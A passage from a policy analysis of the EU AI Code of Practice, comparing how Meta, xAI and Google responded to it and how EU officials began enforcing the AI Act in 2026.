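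The Code also extends the Act's standard of quality, though this is less obvious. Article 55 uses "state of the art" to describe the protocols and tools for evaluating models. The Code also applies the phrase to the framework, risk modelling and risk estimation, and its glossary defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice". On a strict reading, a signatory that manages risk as well as its best competitor could still fall short. However, the chapter allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Many other measures require only what is "appropriate", which can mean best practice.

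Some lawyers thought the chapter had too little detail. Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, observed that the final version had cut back the description of what frameworks should contain and put more weight on general principles, leaving "a lack of clarity". Meta complained about both uncertainty and over-reach, which are hard to fix together because a more detailed chapter would have been clearer but given Meta more to object to.

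The companies' strongest argument that the Code exceeds the Act concerns external testing. Recital 114 of the Act refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, whereas the Code requires signatories to arrange independent external tests in addition to their own. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as another that it can use as a reference, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call of 20 working days, and found none. After release, signatories must generally give external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules and publish their findings.

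A lawyer for Meta could fairly say that the Code's drafters made external testing the default when the Act treats it as an option. The Commission's best reply is that external testing is "appropriate" for the most capable models, because a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to test it gently. This is a sound policy argument, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the Act, because the legislators wrote "or" between internal and external testing.

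The Code also adds model reports, though the legislators partly foresaw this. Signatories must submit the reports without being asked and, for their most capable models, update them at least every six months unless little has changed. Article 53 requires providers to hand over documentation only on request, and Article 55 doesn't require routine submissions or updates. But under Article 56, as passed in 2024, companies taking part in a code are expected to report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done.

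The reports should delay releases less than the companies feared. The AI Office does not approve models under the Code, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable. A signatory that the office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim version on time. Testing is likely to take longer. The European Commission's text gives at least 20 working days, or about a month, as an appropriate period for most evaluations, but a company can run much of this testing alongside the tests it would do anyway.

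Security is a simpler case because the Act's wording is so vague. Signatories must decide which attackers they need to withstand, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An appendix lists safeguards such as encrypting the model's parameters, checking staff backgrounds and isolating the model so that it cannot copy itself to outside systems. Signatories may replace any listed safeguard with another that achieves the same aim, and recital 115 already mentions securing model weights and controlling access to them, which weakens the argument that such a list belongs in a technical standard.

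In one respect the Code's security rules require less than the Act. They exempt any model less capable than a model whose parameters are publicly available for download, and they stop applying once a company publishes its own model's parameters. Article 55 of the Act contains neither exception. These exceptions favour companies that release their models' parameters, as Meta did with Llama.

For serious incidents, the Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that run from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

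- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Most of the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents come from Article 73 of the Act, which sets limits of two, ten and fifteen days for incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Borrowing these figures is about the most modest way to give "without undue delay" a practical meaning, though a company could argue that legislators deliberately set no deadline for models. The Code also lets a company leave the root cause out of its first report and supply it later.

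The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the other events on the Code's list but does not mention cybersecurity breaches as such, so the drafters added both this category and its five-day deadline. The Commission's guidelines are consistent with the Code, but they do not bind the courts.

### How much was new for the large developers?

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". It cited assessments that found that almost no developer had defined acceptable levels of risk. In one assessment, fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. This supports the companies' claim that the Code is burdensome, but it doesn't show that the Code exceeds the Act, because the Act could also require more than companies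 were doing.

The least novel requirement was a written safety framework. Meta, Google and xAI had all promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one, and each had published at least a draft before the Code came out. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. To follow the Code, Meta would have had to add loss of control, harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear risks.

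The bigger change was that an outsider would see whether a company followed its own framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), existing frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. The Code requires signatories to check their own adherence, send the AI Office an unredacted framework and report the results of their model evaluations, though it does not require a full standardised external audit. A company that already tests carefully would mostly face more paperwork, while one that had published a framework and done little with it would have to change how it works.

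*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that if some developers already publish detailed capability thresholds or engage outside auditors, that is evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical or premature. It also notes that California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, including for models they use only internally. A company that has written a framework for California has already done part of the work needed to follow the Code.

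### Documentation and trade secrets

The documentation form adds little to the Act. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it covers the model's architecture and design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. Annex XI of the Act requires largely the same information, and signatories may record it in another format. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* sets one new deadline, normally 14 days, for signatories to answer a company that builds on their model and needs more information. Signatories must also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after release, though Article 54 already requires the EU representatives of foreign developers to keep technical documentation for that long.

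The transparency chapter mostly protects the companies' trade secrets. Officials may request only items that are "strictly necessary" for their work, and Article 78 of the Act obliges them to keep the answers confidential. Companies that build on a model receive only the information meant for them, and Article 53 protects trade secrets in those disclosures too.

The objection is stronger against the safety chapter. Signatories must send their model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A report describes the model's architecture and training method in general terms, and the techniques the company plans to use to develop it over the next six months. It also covers discoveries that materially change the risks, such as a new architecture that uses computing power much more efficiently. This information would be very valuable to a competitor, and Annex XI does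 not require companies to disclose future plans. A legal duty of confidentiality makes a leak less likely but not impossible.

The regulator can't judge the risks of a fast-changing model if the company doesn't disclose the changes. Margoni and King (2026) argue that competing rights and public interests inherently limit trade secrecy. They propose a system in which a public authority mediates between secrecy and disclosure, and suggest that the AI Act may already contain something like it. The Code fits this idea because the AI Office sees the full report, while any published summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

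Whereas Google worries about exposing trade secrets, *Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) argues that the Act lets companies use trade secrecy to obstruct scrutiny, and so risks producing only "symbolic compliance". On that view, unredacted reports close a gap in the Act. CSET also found the Code's Safety and Security chapter too secretive, because signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The trade-secret objection is therefore reasonable as a concern about leaks, but much weaker as a claim that regulators have no right to the information.

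### The complaint that the Code demands too little

Some of the AI Act's negotiators thought that drafts of the Code weakened the Act. In March 2025 eight of them wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. They objected that the draft Code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess and mitigate various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty.

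The draft listed some risks that signatories must always assess and others they could choose to consider. Risks to fundamental rights and democracy were largely on the optional list. The negotiators pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. They thought the draft confused the question of which models are powerful enough to carry extra duties with the question of which risks the developers of those models must examine.

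The final text requires signatories to consider five types of risk for every systemic-risk model: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission's text gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to democratic processes. Signatories then identify which risks are systemic, analyse those and decide whether they are acceptable. So a company can no longer ignore fundamental rights at the outset, but it can still conclude that a risk to them isn't systemic.

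Under the Code, a developer can drop some of the risks it identifies before analysing them further. Only four risks are always treated as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Any other risk counts only if it meets certain conditions, including being specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a model gives biased hiring advice, for example, its developer could argue that much smaller models do the same, so the risk isn't systemic and needs no further analysis.

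The drafters had the better legal argument about this kind of filter, which the negotiators had criticised. The Act itself defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the negotiators were largely objecting to wording they had agreed to themselves. The experts who drafted the chapter urged the Commission to go further and state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The negotiators were right about the optional list, however, since a code cannot make a legal duty voluntary.

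Their letter also contains a constitutional argument that Meta could have used. Citing the Court of Justice, they wrote that only the legislature can adopt the essential rules on a subject, so the Commission may not rewrite those rules through a code. They were objecting to a code that removed duties, but the principle applies equally to one that adds them.

### What the objection is worth against a voluntary code

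That principle has limited force here because any measure that goes beyond the Act binds only companies that choose to sign the Code, and they can withdraw. Under Article 53(4), Meta can leave out the complaints procedure or the outside tests and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. If the Commission tried to fine Meta merely for departing from the Code, the company would have a strong defence.

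The Code could demand more than the AI Act even though the Commission found it adequate. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the Commission linked particular commitments to particular duties in the Act, such as incident reporting to Article 55(1)(c). The Commission therefore considers the Code sufficient to meet those duties, but a provider might also meet them by doing less.

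In practice, officials may find it hard to separate the Act's requirements from the Code's. The Code is the one detailed text they have already approved, and they suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with it. In preliminary comments on AI agents, the European Commission wrote that the Act's risk-management duties are "operationalised for example" in specific measures of the safety chapter. "For example" leaves room for other methods, but officials clearly look to the Code first. Lawyers writing for Mondaq call it "soft law", meaning rules that will apply in practice, and CSET describes it as a signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from companies that comply in other ways.

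How much it harms Meta to be judged against the Code depends on the measure. Using the Code to check Meta's technical documentation does no harm, because the Act already lists what the documentation must contain. For a vague duty such as adequate cybersecurity, the Code is a fair starting point, provided that the Commission accepts other safeguards that work as well. The objection to using the Code this way still holds where the Code adds to the Act's requirements. If Meta relied on its own staff to test a model and officials treated the lack of outside evaluators as a defect, Meta would have to hire some or defend its reading of Article 55, possibly in court and with a large fine at stake. Many companies would hire the evaluators, which would make an optional measure compulsory in practice.

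The Portuguese government's guide *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* explains that the Commission may also approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which gives it general validity across the EU. Even if the Commission approved this Code, companies could comply with the AI Act by other means.

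## Why did xAI sign one chapter and Google all three?

Google and xAI shared much of Meta's criticism of the Code but signed anyway. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the whole text. A day later, just before the Commission published the first list of signatories, xAI said it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. Both companies objected to the copyright rules, but only xAI left out the copyright chapter.

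### xAI's statement and what it means in law

xAI announced its decision in a short post on X, which Shah quotes in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company wrote that it "supports AI safety" and that the AI Act and the Code "have a portion that promotes AI safety". It called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions were clearly "over-reach".

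xAI did not name a single requirement, and it made no specific complaint about the transparency chapter. It also ran the Act and the Code together. If its quarrel was with the Act, leaving chapters unsigned would not help, because the duties in Article 53 apply anyway. Reuters asked whether xAI planned to sign the other two chapters and, according to Shah, got no reply. More than a year later, the Commission still listed the company for the safety chapter alone.

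Two weeks before xAI signed, the Commission confirmed that companies could choose among the chapters, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out* (2025). The Commission says xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". The Act uses nearly the same phrase for any provider that follows no code, so xAI's signature changes nothing on those two subjects.

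xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the hardest part of the Code. It contains 32 of the 40 measures and applies only to the most advanced models. The other two chapters largely concern what outsiders can learn or complain about. Businesses that build on a model receive information about it, and rightsholders get a complaints procedure and information about the company's web crawlers.

The public would have learned little more if xAI had signed all three chapters. Most of the documentation under the Code goes to officials and business customers, and xAI must publish a summary of its training content whether or not it signs.

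### Three explanations for the partial signature

The most charitable explanation is that xAI meant what it said about safety. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed. The bill would have applied to xAI too, so supporting it could have hurt his own company. The chapter xAI signed covers the risk Musk talks about most, loss of control over a model.

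xAI's conduct at the time fits this explanation less well. Three weeks before its announcement it had released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish with a new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it for this in public. The chapter requires a report of that kind, though it goes to the AI Office. xAI may have been promising to do better, but the signature alone can't show that.

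A more cynical reading, that xAI signed because it was an easy way to be known as a safety company, explains only part of its choice. xAI already had the duties in Article 55, the Commission could not fine anyone for another year, and a signatory can leave whenever it likes. But by signing, xAI agreed to send officials its framework and model reports without redactions, and gave them a detailed list against which to check its work. A desire for publicity also does not explain why xAI left out the transparency chapter, which would have added little work because the documentation form mostly repeats the Act.

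xAI may have rejected the copyright chapter because of Grok's training data. The company trains Grok on web pages it crawls and on posts from X, and the chapter would have committed it to rules on crawling, safeguards against infringing output and a complaints procedure. As with Meta, rightsholders could later have cited those commitments against it.

xAI is less likely to have been trying to keep secrets from the Commission, because the model reports it agreed to submit under the safety chapter are at least as sensitive as anything in the transparency chapter. If xAI was protecting its data, it was probably more worried about rightsholders and competitors than about officials.

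The three motives are compatible. xAI may have signed the safety chapter out of conviction or for publicity, and rejected the copyright chapter out of concern about data.

xAI may also simply have wanted the most legal certainty in return for the fewest awkward promises. An approved code helps a company most where the law is vaguest, and the Act is vaguest on safety, which is the chapter xAI signed. The Act is more precise about documentation, so signing the transparency chapter adds less certainty. Following the copyright chapter doesn't protect a company if a publisher sues it.

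### Does the California lawsuit show that xAI was protecting its data?

On 29 December 2025, five months after its announcement about the Code, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a Californian law on training data. The law took effect three days later and requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind their systems. The summary has to cover twelve topics, including:

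- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number and types of data points;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material;
- whether the developer bought or licensed it.

In its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI argues that developers compete by finding good sources of data that others have missed. If OpenAI discovered that xAI was training on an important dataset, xAI says, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too, so naming a source would be enough to destroy xAI's advantage. xAI wrote that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It therefore claims that California is taking its property without compensation. It also claims that the law is too vague and violates its right to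 free speech by compelling it to publish.

xAI's lawsuit supports the view that the company cares unusually strongly about keeping its data sources secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their Californian disclosures and did not sue. Both had signed all three chapters of the Code, while xAI had rejected two.

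AB 2013's link to the Code is weaker than it looks, because the law requires publication, whereas the Code's transparency chapter mainly covers confidential information for officials and business customers, and its copyright chapter does not require signatories to list their datasets. The closest European equivalent to the Californian law is the training-content summary, which xAI had to provide whether or not it signed. It published one for Grok 4.5 in July 2026, while it was still fighting AB 2013.

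xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is guarded. Where the template asks for the most relevant domain names that the company crawled, xAI lists types of site, such as patent databases and "region-specific portals". On copyright opt-outs, it writes that it respects opt-out signals and gives one example, that it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out. It does not mention robots.txt or any other protocol for websites. This fits with a wish to reveal as little as possible. But xAI did disclose the broad kinds of data it used, and Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found that it reported the same six kinds as Meta and OpenAI.

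xAI also sues over laws that have nothing to do with training data. It challenged Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*. In July it sued Minnesota over a ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). The Californian case may therefore say as much about xAI's attitude to state regulation in general as about its data.

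Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that one could "plausibly say xAI doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". That is hard to reconcile with xAI's signature on a chapter that requires many reports to a regulator. It would be more accurate to say that xAI objects to disclosure to the public.

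Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law in early March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, CGTN's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract" because the company had not shown specifically how its datasets differed from its competitors'. xAI appealed, and a panel of judges appeared sceptical at the hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

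These rulings are weak evidence of xAI's motives, because a company can be sincerely worried even when its legal claim is weak. xAI's post about the Code is stronger evidence against the theory, because in it xAI complained about copyright and innovation but did not mention trade secrets. Google did raise trade secrets, and it signed all three chapters.

### What Google said when it signed

Kent Walker, president of global affairs and chief legal officer at Google's parent company Alphabet, explained the decision in a short blog post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. He wrote that Google was signing "with the hope that this Code, as applied," would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools as they became available. He added that "prompt and widespread deployment is important" and that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to Europe's economy by 2034. That estimate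 is an argument for releasing products quickly, not for the Code itself.

Walker thought the final version came closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than the first drafts. He was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, and he gave three examples:

- departures from EU copyright law;
- steps that slow approvals;
- requirements that expose trade secrets.

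Walker's complaint about slower approvals is puzzling, since the AI Office does not approve models under the Code. He may have meant the tests and reports that a company has to finish before a release. His complaints about copyright and trade secrets are easier to match to specific provisions, but a complaint about outside testing would have been stronger than either, and he did not make one.

He ended by promising to work with the AI Office so that the Code would be "proportionate and responsive" to changes in AI, and to be "an active voice in supporting a pro-innovation approach". Google was telling the Commission it would follow the Code and lobby over how officials applied it. Their interpretation matters because much of the Code depends on terms such as "appropriate", and a company can gain a good deal if officials read them generously.

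### How the three statements compare

The table compares Walker's post with Joel Kaplan's announcement for Meta, made twelve days before it, and xAI's, made the day after it. Kaplan's words come from Bloomberg Law and CIO Insider.

| Subject | Kaplan, for Meta | Walker, for Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's approach | Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI" | The Act and the Code "risk slowing" AI in Europe | Parts are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" |
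| Scope | Measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" | Possible "departures from EU copyright law" | Copyright provisions are "over-reach" |
| Legal certainty | The Code brings "legal uncertainties" | No complaint | No complaint |
| New models | Over-reach "will throttle" their development and deployment | Some requirements "could chill" their development and deployment | No separate point |
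| European business | The Code will stunt companies that build on the models | Competitiveness could suffer | No separate point |
| Slower approvals | No complaint | A concern | No complaint |
| Trade secrets | No complaint | A concern | No complaint |
| Anything positive | Nothing | The final text improved on the drafts | One portion promotes safety |
| Decision | Signs nothing | Signs all three chapters | Signs the safety chapter |

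Kaplan and Walker both think the rules could hold back the development and deployment of AI models in Europe, and they expect European businesses to suffer as a result. They also suspect that the Code goes further than existing law, although Kaplan is referring to the AI Act and Walker to copyright law. Walker's criticism is more specific, because he names three kinds of requirement and Kaplan names none.

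Kaplan and Walker differ mostly in how certain they are. Kaplan writes that over-reach "will" throttle new models, while Walker writes that certain requirements "could" chill them. Kaplan objects to the text itself, which Meta could not change by signing, whereas Walker objects largely to how it might be applied, which Google could hope to influence.

Meta and Google seem to disagree outright only about legal certainty. Meta's Joel Kaplan complained that the Code created uncertainty. Google made no such complaint and signed the Code, whose main selling point was that it reduces legal uncertainty.

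What the companies said about the Code in July 2025 is poor evidence of what they were willing to commit to. xAI used harsher language than Google and, like Meta's Kaplan, used the word "over-reach", yet it signed the longest chapter.

### Why a critic might still sign

Google disliked parts of the AI Act as well as parts of the Code, and refusing to sign would have freed it only from the Code. Kroet, in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*, wrote that signatories would get more legal certainty, while other companies would face more inspections. Bertuzzi, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Even a modest reduction would be valuable to Google, because a fine of 3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion would be $10.5 billion.

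The Commission's offer also matched Walker's stated wish for prompt deployment, because the AI Office had promised to help signatories avoid delays to new models. A company that plans to release several models a year has good reason to want that help.

Signing also gives a company a say in how officials apply the Code. The signatories have since set up the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that membership is optional and that most signatories have joined. Meta has no seat because it did not sign. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with the safety and copyright chapters. Google's three reservations mainly concern these chapters.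 The group did not exist when Google signed, but Google could reasonably expect officials to listen more to companies that had signed.

Signing is less risky for Google because it can withdraw at any time. If it found the AI Office's application of the Code intolerable, it could leave and defend its own measures, as Meta has to do now. Leaving would be embarrassing, and officials would want to know why, so the right to withdraw is probably more useful to Google as leverage in negotiations than as something it plans to exercise.

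Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, but there was some pressure to sign because staying out could mean more scrutiny.

All these reasons applied to Meta too, so they alone can't explain why Meta and Google chose differently. The clearest difference is what each had already said. Kaplan had called the Code "unworkable" in February, and Meta was campaigning for a pause in the Act. Google had submitted comments on the drafts and could present the final version as an improvement.

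Google also could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, but it signed all three, even though copyright came first on Walker's list of concerns. The crawling rules may have been less of a burden for Google than they would have been for xAI. Since 2023 Google has let websites use robots.txt to keep their content out of training for its Gemini models, so it was already doing part of what the copyright chapter requires.

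### Why the other companies signed

OpenAI announced on 11 July, the day after the Code came out, that it intended to sign. It was the second leading developer to commit, after Mistral AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made the signature conditional on the AI Board approving the text. The company said the Code reinforced what it already did, and cited its Preparedness Framework (its rules for managing severe risks), its reports on new models and its use of outside testers.

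Most of the post is about business. OpenAI used it to launch a European programme covering data centres, schools, start-up funds and partnerships with governments. A company that wants European governments as customers has an interest in good relations with the Commission.

OpenAI also had reservations, but expressed them more gently than Google. It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups, and complained that Europe had too often focused on regulation. It also asked the EU to assess how its rules affect the supply of AI's "raw materials, including energy and training data". Copyright law is one of the main limits on training data in Europe, so OpenAI probably shared some of Google's and xAI's concern.

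Anthropic announced its decision on 21 July and was the most positive of the American companies. It said the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported, and cited its own safety policy as an example. This is a plausible reason, since Anthropic had built much of its reputation on publishing such policies. Signing was also convenient, because complying would be easier for Anthropic than for competitors whose existing practices were further from the Code.

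Microsoft was more cautious. On the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) quotes him as saying that Microsoft's goal was "to find a way to be supportive" and reports that he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Like Walker, he put the working relationship with the regulator ahead of the merits of the text.

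Mistral signed after its chief executive's call for a delay failed, and its reasons have to be inferred. It is much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so following an approved text is probably cheaper for it than designing and defending its own method. Mistral also competes for European customers who may prefer a supplier that follows European rules.

When OpenAI backed the separate content-marking code in 2026, it reminded readers that it had been the first US company to sign the Code.

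## How did EU officials respond to the three choices?

EU officials said very little in public about the three companies. The Commission warned that Meta could face more scrutiny for refusing to sign, noted in one sentence what xAI still had to prove, and put Google on its list of signatories. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Meta had faced more scrutiny as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers the Commission was known to be questioning most closely, had both signed the whole Code.

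### The warning to Meta

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, gave the clearest reply to Joel Kaplan's announcement. According to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*, he told Bloomberg that providers who don't sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny". The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reports that a Commission spokesperson, whom it doesn't name, gave Politico a similar answer, calling the Code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and mentioning the risk of more scrutiny.

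Both statements were warnings about procedure, and neither claimed that Meta's models were unsafe, that the company was breaking the law or that Kaplan had misread the Code. Regnier's first point restated the Act, and his second raised only a possibility, with no detail about what officials would check or when. This restraint was sensible because the Commission might one day have to decide whether to fine Meta, and calling the company reckless in July 2025 would have given Meta's lawyers grounds to complain of bias.

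Officials may also have had other companies in mind. Several large developers, including Google, had not yet announced their decisions when Kaplan posted his statement, so the Commission had good reason to remind them that not signing had disadvantages.

The Commission said even less about xAI and Google. Its one sentence on xAI restates the law and doesn't respond to the company's criticism of the copyright rules. No official seems to have replied publicly to the three complaints Kent Walker made on Google's behalf. The Commission lists Google like any other signatory.

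There is no known comment on the three decisions from Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, the experts who chaired the drafting, or members of the European Parliament. But Virkkunen and several members of Parliament spoke on the record in 2026 about how the Commission should enforce the AI Act. Their remarks are the best available evidence of how much signing the code matters to officials.

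### What the Signatory Taskforce discussed

Meta has no seat on the Signatory Taskforce, and it is unclear whether xAI has one. The European Commission lists the members in the group's rules of procedure, the Vademecum, not on its main page about the Code.

The Taskforce's fourth meeting took place on 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began. Digital Magazin, a German technology site, gives the fullest account of what the AI Office told signatories about three parts of the Code:

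- **Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5).** A company can analyse how people actually use a model as part of its monitoring, and feed the results into its assessment of systemic risk.
- **Marginal risk.** Some clauses let a developer release a riskier model because competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. The AI Office said companies could use them only in exceptional circumstances, with strict evidence and procedures.
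- **Web crawlers (Measure 1.3(4)).** Signatories must publish information about their crawlers, how these handle robots.txt and what else they do to respect copyright opt-outs. They must also give rightsholders a way to receive automatic notice of changes.

Monitoring matters because tests before release cover only the uses that testers thought of. If many people start using a model for something else, the company may need to assess the risk again. The AI Office said that usage data can be part of monitoring, which leaves companies some choice of method.

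Officials were firmest about marginal risk. Without strict conditions, each developer could point to the others' weak safeguards to justify its own, and standards would fall across the industry. The AI Office told signatories that referring to competitors was not enough. But it hasn't settled how a company should prove that a rival's model is as unsafe as its own, so a lot will depend on how officials judge individual cases.

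The part on crawlers mostly explained a commitment already in the Code. It is still useful to publishers, who can't sensibly block a crawler without knowing its name or whether it obeys robots.txt.

Digital Magazin overstates the legal effect of the Taskforce meeting. It describes the outcome as new requirements for developers, whereas CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office "discussed" how usage data could support monitoring. Nothing suggests that a Taskforce meeting can add to the Code. Digital Magazin also suggests that usage data could move a model into the class with extra safety duties, but that classification depends on training compute or a decision by the Commission.

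Meta probably missed little information by not attending the meeting, because the AI Office published a report on it on 3 August. But unlike signatories, Meta cannot object to an interpretation it considers too strict while officials are still forming their view. This would be a serious disadvantage if officials used the Code to judge companies that had rejected it.

### The first requests for information

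The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models and so is well placed to know, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The date of 29 August in a law firm's article on Mondaq must be wrong, because two news outlets had reported the requests on 26 August. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published on the weekend of the 29th.

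The requests covered two subjects. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. She didn't name them. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model;
- how they protect the physical infrastructure that it runs on;
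- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

Virkkunen said the Commission had sent the other requests to developers that had not published the training-content summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Reports differ on how many companies received questions. Euractiv and the article on Mondaq say that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, gives more than 30 as the total. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Her figures add up to about 30, so AFP's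 version is probably more accurate.

The Commission chose which companies to send copyright questions based on whether they had published a summary and answered officials' earlier questions, not on whether they had signed the Code. A signatory that had published no summary could expect a request, while a company that had rejected the Code could avoid one by doing both. The exact rule is a little uncertain, because the article on Mondaq describes companies that had done neither, whereas Virkkunen said one failure was enough. Under her version, a company with a good summary could still receive a request because it had ignored an informal letter.

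xAI had published a summary and Meta appears to have done so too, so neither was an obvious target under these criteria. Neither company has said whether it answered the AI Office's informal questions about copyright.

Signing may have made companies slightly less likely to receive the safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them. The Taskforce makes such contact easier, but companies can also talk to regulators without signing the Code. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers throughout the year before enforcement. Virkkunen later confirmed that the recipients of the requests included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed, and Chinese companies.

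### Officials are using the Code as a benchmark

The spokesperson's description of the Code as a "solid benchmark" has proved more accurate than the warning about scrutiny. Mätzler writes that the first requests show what the AI Office expects providers to have done by now, including signing the Code "or complying with its three chapters another way".

If the AI Office applies that standard, it is asking too much of companies that have not signed, because they are free to omit measures that only the Code requires. But the phrase is Mätzler's summary, and he may have been brief. The AI Office has not published the requests.

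Virkkunen has also publicly blurred the distinction between the Code and the Act. In Lisbon in November 2026, she told journalists that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Code makes outside testing the default, while the Act allows internal testing. Virkkunen also told reporters in October that the Commission had sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations along with its requests.

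Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the law, presented outside evaluation to journalists as a legal duty, although it is one of the Code's additions. Her remark is the best evidence so far for Kaplan's complaint about scope. It has no legal force, and she may have been simplifying. Commission lawyers would have to be more careful if they wanted to fine a company for testing its models only with its own staff. But the remark adds to the pressure on non-signatories to hire outside evaluators.

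### Did Meta or xAI face more scrutiny?

As of early December 2026, no public evidence showed that the Commission had sent either company a request, evaluated its models or opened proceedings because the company had not signed. The table shows what was publicly known by then about the Commission's actions under the Act's rules on models.

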